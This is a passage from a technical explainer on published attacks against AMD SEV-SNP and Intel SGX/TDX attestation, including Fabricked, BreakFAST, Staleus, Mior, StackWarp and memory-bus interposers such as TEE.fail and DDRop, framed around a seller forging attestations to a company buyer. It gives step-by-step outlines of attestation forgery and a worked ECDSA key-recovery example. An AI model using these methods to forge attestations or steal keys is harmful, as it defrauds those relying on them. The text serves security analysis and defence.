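2. The hypervisor creates a device range that covers the ownership table and then starts SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor writes the protective entries, but no device answers at that destination, so the network discards them.
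3. Start-up finishes without an error. The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there, including permission to rewrite the table itself.

To cheat the company's buyer, the seller would start the agreed revenue program, copy its encrypted measurement and shut it down. The seller would then start a program that always reports high revenue and paste the copied measurement into its context page. When this program requests an attestation, it supplies the buyer's challenge and the false verdict, and the Secure Processor signs them along with the agreed program's measurement. All five of the buyer's checks pass. The swap worked every time in tests by Schlüter and colleagues. Earlier attackers had made a similar swap by tampering with memory modules, but Fabricked needs only software.

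The team also used the attack to turn on debugging in a virtual machine that had already attested with debugging off. They couldn't set the encrypted debugging bit directly, but any change to its block's ciphertext scrambles the whole block, which leaves the bit on half the time. In 1,006 experiments, this took an average of 1.97 tries and about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the failed tries.

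As on TDX, debugging gives the host access to all of the virtual machine's memory. The seller could let the agreed program run, find the revenue total in memory, and raise it just before the program compares it with the set level.

### BreakFAST

Unlike Fabricked, which needs modified boot firmware, BreakFAST, published in May, needs only control of the hypervisor. It targets a second part of Infinity Fabric, a control network through which software configures every unit on the chip. Each request on this network has a privilege level. Requests from the Secure Processor have the highest level and those from the main cores have the lowest, so the hypervisor can't change security-critical settings.

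In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde got the Secure Processor to change them. This is a confused deputy attack, in which the attacker tricks a more privileged component into acting on the attacker's behalf. The Secure Processor is designed to copy data into a virtual machine's memory at the hypervisor's request if that machine allows debugging. The team started a dummy virtual machine that allowed debugging, then moved the address range of a component on the chip so that it overlapped with the dummy's memory. The Secure Processor checked the address, which looked like ordinary memory, and wrote to it. The network instead delivered the data to the component, with the Secure Processor's privileges.

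The component, called FASTREG, was undocumented. The team worked out that it gives access to the whole control network through a movable window. Graphics cards and network cards can read and write memory without involving the main cores, but a unit called the IOMMU normally checks the ownership table before letting them. The team used FASTREG to turn off that one check. A consumer graphics card could then overwrite the context page, and the team wrote in a false measurement much as in Fabricked.

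They did this 100,000 times without a failure, and each attempt took about a millisecond. The timing is easy because a virtual machine's request for an attestation passes through the hypervisor, which can pause the machine until the swap is complete. The attack worked on both Zen 5 and Zen 4, the previous generation of AMD's processor design. After using BreakFAST to turn on debugging, the team restored the original context page, so a later attestation would again show debugging off.

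BreakFAST matters most when the seller rents a bare-metal server from a cloud company. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud companies restrict firmware changes on these servers, so this seller probably couldn't use Fabricked. But the seller installs the hypervisor, and location evidence would correctly place the machine in the cloud company's data centre. Data Center Execution Assurance would reveal a modified hypervisor, but it does not yet work on AMD.

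### Staleus

The third attack in the series makes the Secure Processor work with outdated data, although its traffic still goes to the right place. The main cores keep recently used data in caches and write it back to memory later, so memory sometimes contains an older value. Normally, when the Secure Processor reads or writes memory, the hardware checks the caches for anything newer. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor could turn this check off for the Secure Processor by changing a setting.

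If the Secure Processor then reads a page, it may get an old version. If it writes to a page, the caches may later overwrite that data with their own, even though the main cores no longer have permission to write there. A host can exploit this by filling the cache with data of its choice just before it hands the page over.

In one demonstration, the researchers started a virtual machine with debugging on, saved its encrypted context page and shut it down. They then started the proper virtual machine with debugging off and, once it was running, used Staleus to give it a second context page made from the saved copy. The Secure Processor accepted this page as genuine and let the host read and write the machine's memory.

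In another, they made a virtual machine lose random numbers that its operating system had just generated. The program that had requested them got whatever was already in memory instead. If it uses that data to make an encryption key, the host may be able to guess the key, which could make the relay attack on attested TLS possible. The researchers also inserted their own code into a running machine's operating system.

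The attestation is still genuine, because the right program started and the hardware measured it correctly. The context page contains the measurement, so a forgery may be possible, but the researchers did not demonstrate one. This makes little difference to the buyer of the company, because the revenue program requests its attestation after it reaches a verdict, and by then the seller could have changed the figures. The attestation should look normal, because the original context page still records that debugging is off.

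Staleus also suggests how hard it would be for outsiders to find every such flaw. On each of the three processor generations that support SEV-SNP, the researchers counted between 7 and 10 million settings on the control network that returned a value other than a blank or a refusal. Reading or changing some settings crashes the machine, and a reboot takes about five minutes. If every test caused a crash, trying each bit in just one of the network's 4,096 blocks would take 80 years. AMD could search far more efficiently because it has the internal documentation. The researchers found four other settings that redirect the Secure Processor's traffic. Their attempts to use these timed out, but they think someone who knew the platform better might succeed.

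### Mior

Mior, published in November 2026, corrupts the ownership table at start-up, as Fabricked does. Instead of discarding the Secure Processor's writes, it sends them to the memory of a graphics card that the host controls, according to The Hacker News in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team believes that the Secure Processor reads the entries back to check them, and the card can return the expected values. Start-up therefore finishes without an error, while part of the real table stays blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

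The hypervisor can then rewrite the table's protections. In the first test, the team turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had it off, then used the Secure Processor's own commands to read and write the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose attestations then described the harmless program. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding switched on, so requiring that feature does not protect a buyer from Mior.

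The attack succeeded a thousand times without a failure on the team's processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, which shows that it is very reliable on that model. This is little evidence about whether it works on other models. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no machine of either generation whose BIOS it could change. A dishonest seller could avoid this uncertainty by buying an EPYC 9135.

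Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. A buyer who insisted on firmware with that fix could still have accepted an attestation report forged with Mior.

### Skyfall and StackWarp

Two other software attacks from 2026 weaken SEV-SNP without forging attestations. Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, leaks part of a virtual machine's saved state. When a hypervisor deliberately makes the machine fail to start, the processor has already loaded that data into a cache and doesn't clear it. The hypervisor can then read it through Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of timing flaws in AMD processors that became public in July 2025.

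The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. They had modified the machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which made the test easier than a real attack. According to The Hacker News, the team believes a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared. Skyfall could expose a top price that a buyer sends to the seller's machine, but it does not help the seller fake a revenue verdict.

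StackWarp, an attack from the German research centre CISPA, alters how a program runs. A running program keeps temporary values in a part of memory called the stack, along with the addresses it should return to when it finishes each task. The processor tracks its place on the stack with a stack pointer, and AMD's processors have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control bit that turns the circuit on and off. Two threads can share one processor core, and a hypervisor that changes the bit from one thread can shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other. *StackWarp* reports shifts of up to 640 bytes at a time.

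The program then uses the wrong temporary values or returns to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues used this to recover a private RSA key, log in through OpenSSH without the password, and gain administrator rights in two ways. According to CISPA's press release *StackWarp* (2026), the attacker never has to read the virtual machine's unencrypted memory.

A seller might use the same method to change what the revenue program does after the hardware has measured it. But the seller would have to work out which shift produces a favourable verdict in that program, or find another way into the virtual machine. The buyer can make this harder by agreeing only to a program image without a remote login service. The buyer can also reject virtual machines that allow two threads per core, because the attestation includes that setting.

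### Whether the attacker's powers are realistic

The attacks need different degrees of control over the machine:

| Attack | Published | What the host must control | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor | Altered execution and leak |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Leak, altered execution and forgery |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | Leak, altered execution and forgery |
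| Staleus | August 2026 | Hypervisor | Leak and altered execution |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | Leak |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Leak, altered execution and forgery |

SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine even from someone who controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and so nearly everything on an ordinary server. An attack on it can therefore fairly assume that control. AMD asks customers to trust the hardware, its microcode, the Secure Processor's firmware and the contents of their own virtual machine, and states in its documentation that the hypervisor and the boot firmware are untrusted. AMD could reply to TEE.fail that physical attacks were out of scope, but according to the researchers' own summaries, it accepted that the attacks in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus*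 (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) were both in scope.

AMD still treats some software attacks as out of scope. Its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes a set of techniques that let a hypervisor learn about a virtual machine through features that divide up cache and memory bandwidth. These techniques might expose a buyer's top price, but they don't give the seller a false signature.

Modified boot firmware is the harder condition to meet, because many motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Schlüter and colleagues answer that a remote customer can't rely on this protection, since it has no connection to SEV-SNP, and that large cloud companies often have their own motherboards. They tested on an ASRock board that lets its owner install any firmware. A seller who hosts the revenue program in the office can buy the same board.

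An honest cloud company that runs the hypervisor itself is a good defence against all three forgeries, though it may not have been against Foreshadow. The AMD forgeries also have to be made on the machine whose identifier appears in the attestation. An identifier that a reputable company has endorsed is therefore strong evidence if that company also controls the hypervisor.

Intel TDX has no known software-only forgery, and a Google review that considered hostile boot firmware found no weakness of this kind. That alone is not enough reason for the buyer to ask for Intel hardware, because part of the difference between the two vendors' records may come from how much outsiders can examine. Schlüter and colleagues meant to study both vendors but gave up on Intel because its checks are secret and undocumented. AMD has published much of its firmware, which helped them find the flaws.

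### AMD's fixes

AMD has fixed these flaws one at a time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes Fabricked to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware and lists some Zen 5 products as affected. It rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, a score that assumes no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers used the attack to read a virtual machine's memory. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a list from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, also includes a fix for the older EPYC 7003 series, in platform firmware dated December 15, 2025. The list gives a minimum security version for the fix, and the buyer's agent can compare such a minimum with the version in an attestation. The host can't easily pass off its firmware as newer, because the Secure Processor's signing key depends on the version.

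AMD (2026) also released platform firmware fixes for BreakFAST and warns that the flaw might let an attacker run code in the Secure Processor. That would be worse than anything Giersfeld and colleagues demonstrated, because the Secure Processor holds the attestation key. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes StackWarp to inadequate access controls on the configuration bit and says that mitigations are available.

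AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard Staleus is to exploit. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says practical exploitation depends on a race condition and needs precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report that they could turn on debugging every time, without stepping through the virtual machine's instructions. Their account is more convincing because the hypervisor decides when to call the Secure Processor and when to empty the caches. AMD's bulletin also describes lost updates and corrupted data, which understates an attack that gave the host access to all of a machine's memory.

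The researchers proposed broader repairs. Giersfeld and colleagues want the Secure Processor to use lower privileges for routine requests from the hypervisor, so that an attacker who tricks it gains less. They also want the network to block requests for memory from being sent to a device. Either change might need new hardware. Schlüter and Shinde argue that no untrusted component should be able to configure how a more privileged one exchanges data. Mior suggests that individual patches are not enough, because it corrupted the same table as Fabricked by a route that the earlier fix had left open.

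Each fix also took months to reach the public. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked on August 3, 2025 and about BreakFAST on September 26, and about eight months passed before either became public. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, but here the cloud company may be the attacker. During those months, a host could have known how to forge an attestation while the buyer had no reason to doubt one.

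The details of Mior came out before the repair was complete. AMD lists new Secure Processor firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. But it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. A buyer who receives an SEV-SNP attestation from the seller's own machine during this period should at least insist on the August firmware, and preferably on a host the seller does not control.

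## What it costs to forge an attestation with access to the machine

A software flaw such as Mior is useful to a forger only until the vendor's fix reaches the machines. A seller who can open the server's case can instead attach a circuit board to the memory. This exploits a weakness in the way existing chips encrypt memory, which no software update can remove. Equipment to record a server's memory traffic could cost $170,000 in 2019, but in September 2026 researchers described forging an Intel attestation with $159 of parts. The forger also needs a server, the skill to use the board and some time alone with the machine, which probably cost most sellers more than the parts.

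### Why server chips became exposed

Intel designed early SGX processors to resist memory tampering. The processor encrypted each block of enclave data and attached a tag that would reveal any alteration. It also kept a tree of version numbers, as Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Each write gave the block a new version number, so if the host put back an old copy, the numbers no longer matched. The host couldn't change the stored number to match the old copy, because each level of the tree protected the level below it and the top level never left the processor.

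The tree limited how much memory enclaves could use. The limit was 93.5 MB on the processors that Lee and colleagues studied, and Intel gives a maximum of 256 MB for servers before the third generation of its Xeon Scalable processors. The revenue program and a small company's books would fit in that, but a bank's database or a whole virtual machine would not.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), a paper by Intel engineers, describes two ways to protect more memory while keeping the tree. Intel could store more of the top level inside the processor, but the protected memory would grow only in proportion to the chip space. Or it could add levels to the tree, but the processor would have to fetch more of the tree from memory to check each access, and these fetches already slowed programs that used a lot of enclave memory. Intel removed the tree instead. Third-generation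 Xeon servers could then protect 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB with two, according to Intel. That is about four thousand times the earlier maximum.

The new scheme uses deterministic encryption, and without the tree it no longer guarantees that memory is fresh. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a way to restore freshness on large servers, points out that an attacker can replace a value and its tag with an older pair without the processor detecting it.

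TDX has an optional check that helps a little. Intel (2026) describes a 28-bit integrity value that the processor can store with each cache line, the small block in which it moves data to and from memory. Intel calls this "cryptographic integrity" mode, and calls TDX without the check "logical integrity" mode. A randomly altered block has about one chance in 268 million of matching its integrity value. But the check doesn't detect an old block restored along with its old integrity value, because the two still match.

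Intel acknowledges in its white paper on TDX that TDX does not defend against the replay of memory through physical attacks, though it claims some defence against other kinds of tampering. Linux developers discussed Intel's new design on a public mailing list in August 2020. Dr. Greg (2020), in *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, quoted a draft of the kernel's documentation which said that the design lost integrity and anti-replay protection, and that exploiting this would require an interposer on the system bus. So the people working on SGX knew five years before TEE.fail that an enclave's protection from its own host would depend partly on how hard it was to build an interposer.

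### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

A host can sometimes recover a signing key just by using an interposer to watch encrypted traffic for repetition, even though it can't decrypt the traffic.

Intel's attestation keys belong to a signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the signing program picks a new random number k, called the nonce, which it must keep secret. It then publishes two numbers, r and s, that satisfy

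s × k = h + r × d

where h is the hash of the document and d is the secret key. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number n, so both sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by n. Anyone can know h, r and s. That leaves two unknowns in one equation, so an outsider can't find d. But someone who learns k can solve for d at once.

A real n has 78 digits, but this toy example uses n = 101, with a secret key of 58, a nonce of 27, h = 40, r = 7 and s = 24. The left side is 24 × 27 = 648 and the right side is 40 + 7 × 58 = 446. Both leave a remainder of 42 when divided by 101, so the signature is valid.

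To calculate r, the program has to multiply a fixed point on a mathematical curve by k. To save time, it first prepares a small table of multiples (0, 1, 2 and 3 times the point) and then works through k one base-4 digit at a time, using the table entry for each digit. In base 4, 27 is written 123, because 1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 27. Suppose the program puts each entry it is working on in the same place in memory. A host watching that place would see something like this, with the ciphertexts shortened to two characters:

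| What the program is doing | Value it writes | Ciphertext the host sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the table | Entry 0 | 8C |
| Preparing the table | Entry 1 | 3F |
| Preparing the table | Entry 2 | D1 |
| Preparing the table | Entry 3 | 5A |
| Signing | Entry for the first digit of k | 3F |
| Signing | Entry for the second digit of k | D1 |
| Signing | Entry for the third digit of k | 5A |

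The program always prepares the table in the same order, so the host knows that 3F stands for entry 1, D1 for entry 2 and 5A for entry 3. The digits of the nonce are therefore 1, 2 and 3, and k is 27. Since 24 × 27 leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101, and h is 40, 7 × d must leave a remainder of 2. The only number below 101 that fits is 58, because 7 × 58 = 406 = 4 × 101 + 2, so the host has found the secret key without decrypting anything.

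Programmers usually protect signing code by making it access the same addresses whatever the secret is, but that doesn't help here because the program still has to write the chosen value somewhere, and the attack relies on that value repeating. Early SGX prevented the attack because it would have given Entry 1 a new version number, and so a different ciphertext, when the program wrote it again.

### From $170,000 to less than €50

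In the Membuster attack, Lee and colleagues put an interposer on an ordinary computer with an SGX processor and recorded its memory traffic. SGX leaves memory addresses unencrypted, so they could see which locations a program used and in what order. From this alone, they recovered confidential data from a spelling checker and from Memcached, a program that websites use to store data temporarily. The attack leaked data but did not forge anything.

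They also surveyed the commercial equipment that could record such traffic. One analyser cost $170,000, which became the figure people quoted for an attack on the memory bus. It was probably never a good estimate, because the same survey lists two other analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and a seller with one company to sell would need one for a month at most. Projects that relied on enclaves found high figures reassuring. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in TEE.fail that these projects often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

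Two research groups undermined that argument on September 30, 2025, with attacks on servers that use the older DDR4 memory.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that costs less than €50. The interposer changes addresses on their way to the memory, so that a request for a protected location goes to one the attacker controls. It is cheap partly because it doesn't need to record anything. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch. This defeats the startup check that AMD added after an earlier attack, because the memory has no duplicate addresses while the machine is starting.

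Battering RAM lets a host corrupt or replay the protected memory of both SGX and SEV-SNP. On AMD, the host should also be able to swap one program's measurement for another's, much as Fabricked does. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that the vendors can't easily fix it, because the weakness is in the hardware.

WireTap, an attack by a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observes memory traffic. It uses the kind of dictionary in the toy example, and the equipment cost less than $1,000. In under 45 minutes, it produced a key that let the group forge SGX attestations that passed Intel's own verification software. They tried it on four blockchain networks, including the Secret test network whose seed they obtained. They then recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines on the basis of an attestation, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state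 of permissionless TEEs*.

Among Intel processors, both attacks applied only to third-generation Xeons. A cautious buyer could therefore have insisted on TDX, which runs on newer servers with DDR5 memory, until that advice became outdated four weeks later.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, published on October 28, 2025 by much the same group as WireTap, taps DDR5 memory for under $1,000. DDR5 is faster than DDR4, and many people had assumed it would be much harder to tap. Chuang and colleagues say they needed only tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand supplies. Their logic analysers, which record the signals, were outdated models not intended for this purpose. These were too slow for DDR5, so the group had to slow the memory down. De Meulemeester and colleagues, who later built a faster board, point out that slowing the memory makes the tampering easier to notice. That helps only someone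 near the machine, however, because none of the buyer's five checks covers memory speed.

The board is the simpler part of the attack. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for a server to run SGX or TDX, and the equipment could monitor only one of the sixteen channels that connect them to the processor. The group had to work out how the processor spreads data across the modules, then modify the operating system to send the data they wanted through the monitored channel. They also had to force that data out of the processor's caches, where an interposer can't see it, and control the enclave's execution closely enough to match the traffic to the program's steps. They could then recover the key from a single signing operation.

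The group took the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave. This was a better target than the Quoting Enclave, which signs attestations, because the PCK certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. With the stolen PCK, the group could create attestation keys on an ordinary computer and certify them as if they came from a genuine Quoting Enclave. The machine they took it from was fully updated and had Intel's highest trusted status, "UpToDate". They signed a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at that same status.

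A seller who has stolen a PCK in this way can remove the board and sign forgeries on any computer, so the attack is a one-time cost. Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected, which covers the server processors that ran TDX at the time.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. Schneier describes it as a three-minute attack, possibly because that figure covers only part of the work. The difference could matter to a technician in a data centre, but a seller with the server in their own office has ample time either way.

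### What the forged attestations were good for

Chuang and colleagues tried their stolen keys on software that people were using, although some of the targets were test copies. This is more informative than forging a signature in a laboratory.

The researchers showed that a malicious BuilderNet operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users, though BuilderNet also checks who its operators are. Automata, whose software lets blockchain programs check Intel attestations automatically, had less protection of this kind. Its verifier on a test network accepted a forged attestation.

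dstack, from a company called Phala Network, is a kit for putting existing software into TDX with few changes. Applications that use it rely on its attestation to convince their users, so a forged TDX attestation defeated the protection of all of them. The group demonstrated this on two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat page for a language model. Both ran with no enclave at all and still passed attestation.

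The same demonstration covered Nvidia's graphics processors, which can issue their own attestations. The group obtained a genuine attestation from a graphics processor in another computer and presented it as theirs, without breaking Nvidia's hardware or stealing a key from it. The software in the TDX virtual machine is normally responsible for reporting the right graphics processor, but a user can't rely on that software if the TDX attestation is forged. A negotiating agent built on a large language model would probably run on such a processor, so the host could show the other side valid attestations from Intel and Nvidia while reading the agent's instructions or changing its offers.

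Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to read a private key directly from Secret Network's own enclave, and used that key to obtain the network's master key. They deliberately avoided forgery, though they could have used the stolen PCK to register a false machine. So even if Intel found a way to protect its signing enclaves, other enclaves would still leak.

This method leaks only limited information, though. Intel describes it as building a dictionary for low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. A host can't use it to read a contract, for instance, unless it already has a good idea of what the text might be. A buyer's top price is more worrying. The host might be able to identify it if the price is a round number of thousands and the host can get the program to store known prices in the same place for comparison.

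### What TEE.fail did not show on AMD

TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The keys were of different kinds, so the attack does not amount to a forgery on both vendors' chips.

The group attacked an AMD Zen 5 server, the newest generation, with ciphertext hiding switched on. That feature does not hide the traffic from a board on the memory bus. They recovered signing keys belonging to the customer's software from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestations or forge an attestation, so AMD describes the result as a loss of confidentiality.

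A revenue verdict covered by an AMD attestation was therefore safe from TEE.fail as published. But the host could steal the private key for an encrypted connection to the seller's machine, so a buyer who trusted that connection was still at risk.

This is a weak reason to prefer AMD, because Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior have since made AMD hardware sign false measurements without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, on the older EPYC Milan processors, that extracts the root seed behind the attestation key. The paper also rates attacks on memory as generally less demanding than fault injection, in which the attacker disturbs the chip to cause errors. So a forger with physical access will usually find the memory modules easier to attack than the processor.

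### DDRop

DDRop, from researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, became public in September 2026. It interferes with DDR5 memory instead of eavesdropping on it.

DDR5 uses a new format for memory commands that happens to rule out Battering RAM's trick of redirecting addresses. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that they could make writes disappear instead. A memory module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor, which can then try again. The DDRop board introduces an error on purpose and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write, the processor continues as if the write had succeeded, and the old data stays in memory.

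The old data still decrypts correctly, so a seller could drop the write that subtracts the refund from the revenue program's running total. But the seller would have to find the right write in that particular program. De Meulemeester and colleagues instead chose a target that is the same for every program, the tables TDX uses to translate memory addresses.

Each TDX virtual machine has such tables, which determine the physical memory it can reach. They are in encrypted memory, and only the TDX module may change them. The attack works as follows:

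1. The host arranges for a page of memory to contain old encrypted data of its choosing and then asks the TDX module to turn that page into a new address table.
2. The module writes empty entries to the page, as it should. The interposer drops these writes.
3. The old data remains, and it decrypts into entries that the host has chosen. A virtual machine that the host controls can now reach any physical address in the server.

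According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this works every time. They then used it in two ways, which have different consequences for a negotiator.

The researchers first attacked a victim's virtual machine by switching on debugging. The setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so, as with Fabricked, they could only scramble it, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked the same as before. A host could use this attack to read a buyer's top price. It works only in logical integrity mode, which is the default.

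To forge an attestation, the host starts a rogue virtual machine of its own and uses the false address table to reach the record where the TDX module keeps that machine's measurement. The record is encrypted under the rogue machine's key, so the host can write anything there, and it writes the measurement of a legitimate program. When the rogue machine requests an attestation, the TDX module reports the false measurement, and the attestation passes as genuine.

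A seller could use this to fake the revenue verdict, as with Fabricked. A buyer who asks for the stronger cryptographic integrity mode gets better protection for secrets, but that mode does not prevent the forgery. It detects data written under one machine's key and read under another's, and here the same key applies throughout.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones only read data. One of those earlier attacks, TEE.fail, had already read the key needed to forge any TDX attestation, so DDRop changes less for the company's buyer than the claim suggests.

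Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop doesn't extract a key, so the seller needs the machine and the board each time a rogue virtual machine attests. But every attestation comes from a real TDX machine and carries the right identifier, so location evidence would not expose the forgery. With TEE.fail, the seller can take the key away, but the key identifies the machine it came from.

DDRop also affects SGX on recent servers and AMD SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but the forged attestation they describe is on TDX.

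### Parts, skill, time and the risk of being caught

The $159 for DDRop is the price of parts per set in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly labour. Like the other figures, it also excludes the server. A seller who doesn't already own a server that runs TDX would have to buy one, with its eight memory modules, and would probably spend much more on the server than on the interposer.

The skill required is harder to estimate. DDRop took nine researchers at four institutions. Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists could carry out TEE.fail, which is believable for the soldering but less so for the software, since few hobbyists can trace how a server distributes its data among memory modules and rewrite an operating system to control it. But a second forger doesn't have to repeat the research, because the DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware and, according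 to The Hacker News, is also releasing the attack code. Someone still has to build the board and get the attack running on a particular server, so the seller would probably need to hire a competent engineer for some weeks.

The published attack times of 15 and 45 minutes exclude preparation. They are most useful for judging whether an intruder or a dishonest technician could finish before someone came in. TEE.fail is harder to use in a quick intrusion because it needs laboratory equipment and slows the memory. DDRop is a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could swap in a modified memory module during delivery, without breaking into the data centre.

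The risk of being caught depends almost entirely on where the machine is. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, so this risk is nearly all that deters a forger there. In the seller's own office nobody is watching, and the main expense is the engineer. The price of parts has fallen equally for both, but this has reduced how far a buyer can trust the office machine much more, because a forger there has little risk of being caught.

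None of these costs is likely to rise while today's servers are in use. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future, and Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption engine with new microcode. They want encryption that covers large memories without repeating ciphertexts, but say this needs more research. For now, they recommend that users check where a machine is or accept only individual processors they know are in secure places.

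| Attack | Access | Cost of parts | Result | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membuster (2019) | Interposer and control of the operating system; early SGX | $170,000 to buy one analyser, or from $6,500 a month to rent another | Leaked which addresses a program used | Programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets, at a high cost in speed |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Interposer; SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and altered protected memory | No easy fix; keep attackers away from the machine |
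| WireTap (September 2025) | Interposer; SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX attestations after about 45 minutes | Admit only approved machines |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer and control of the operating system; SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestations after about 15 minutes; on AMD, leaked keys from customers' software | None on existing chips; check the machine's location or identity |
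| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit to install an interposer, and control of the host's software; SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 | Forged the measurement in TDX attestations; read other customers' TDX machines | Cryptographic integrity mode stops the debugging attack but not the forgery |

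## Vendor keys, patches and revocation: can trust be restored after a break?

After a software attack, a vendor can usually restore trust in its attestations by releasing new firmware and certifying new keys. After an interposer attack it can't, because an attacker can use the same interposer to steal the new key too. Some software attacks can also do permanent damage. In 2026 researchers described a way to copy the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, derive all their signing keys. Once someone has copied it, no later firmware can make those keys safe again.

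### What the buyer has to trust the vendor to do

The buyer of the company relies on Intel or AMD to keep its root key secret, certify only keys that belong to genuine chips, judge correctly which firmware is safe, and revoke the certificates of compromised chips. Asad and colleagues add that AMD's customers trust it not to have put a back door in the chip. They describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

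A failure at the vendor would be worse for the buyer than a key stolen from one server, because it could also defeat location evidence. Someone with the vendor's certifying key could issue a certificate that pairs their own key with the identifier of a server in a reputable data centre.

Both vendors have made mistakes. AMD disclosed that its processors did not properly check the signature on microcode, so someone with administrator rights might have loaded a malicious version. Intel kept giving trusted status to machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak for months after the flaw became public. Either company could also certify a key that doesn't belong to a genuine chip, but there seems to be no public case of this.

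Legal compulsion of vendors is so far only a possibility. Intel signs the enclaves that handle its attestation keys, and AMD signs the Secure Processor's firmware, so a government could order either company to sign a version of that code that reports false measurements. It could also order the company not to revoke a compromised chip's certificate, which would be easier to keep secret because the company wouldn't have to do anything.

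There is also no known theft of either vendor's root key, but other records might be just as useful to a thief. Intel keeps a copy of the secret behind each chip's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). AMD lets operators fetch a certificate for new firmware before they install it, which suggests that AMD stores the chips' seeds or something equivalent. A thief with such a database could sign as any chip in it. Websites rely on the same type of certificate chain, and *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) mentions a failure of this kind there, involving a private key at eMudhra, a company that issues website certificates.

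These dangers are small in the sale of a $10m company, since hardly anyone able to steal from Intel or compel its cooperation would do so for $4m. In a much larger deal, the two sides could run the agreed program on both Intel and AMD hardware and accept the result only if both attestations support it.

### How a vendor repairs a break

Intel calls its procedure TCB Recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the set of components on a machine that a verifier has to trust. AMD's procedure is similar:

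1. The vendor writes and signs new firmware, microcode or attestation enclaves that remove the flaw, and gives them a higher security version.
2. The server's owner installs them, often through a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer.
3. The chip derives new keys from the higher version. Intel issues a PCK certificate for each version level, and AMD issues a certificate for each set of firmware versions.
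4. The vendor announces that older versions are no longer safe. Intel changes the status that it publishes for them, while AMD usually lists a minimum version in a bulletin.
5. Verifiers obtain this information and reject attestations from older versions.

After a break, trust returns only when verifiers enforce the updates. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says that all relevant parties must deploy the updates before then. Deployment is slow. The SGX.fail study found that BIOS fixes alone typically took weeks or months to appear, and AMD planned to send server makers part of its Mior fix four months after the first firmware.

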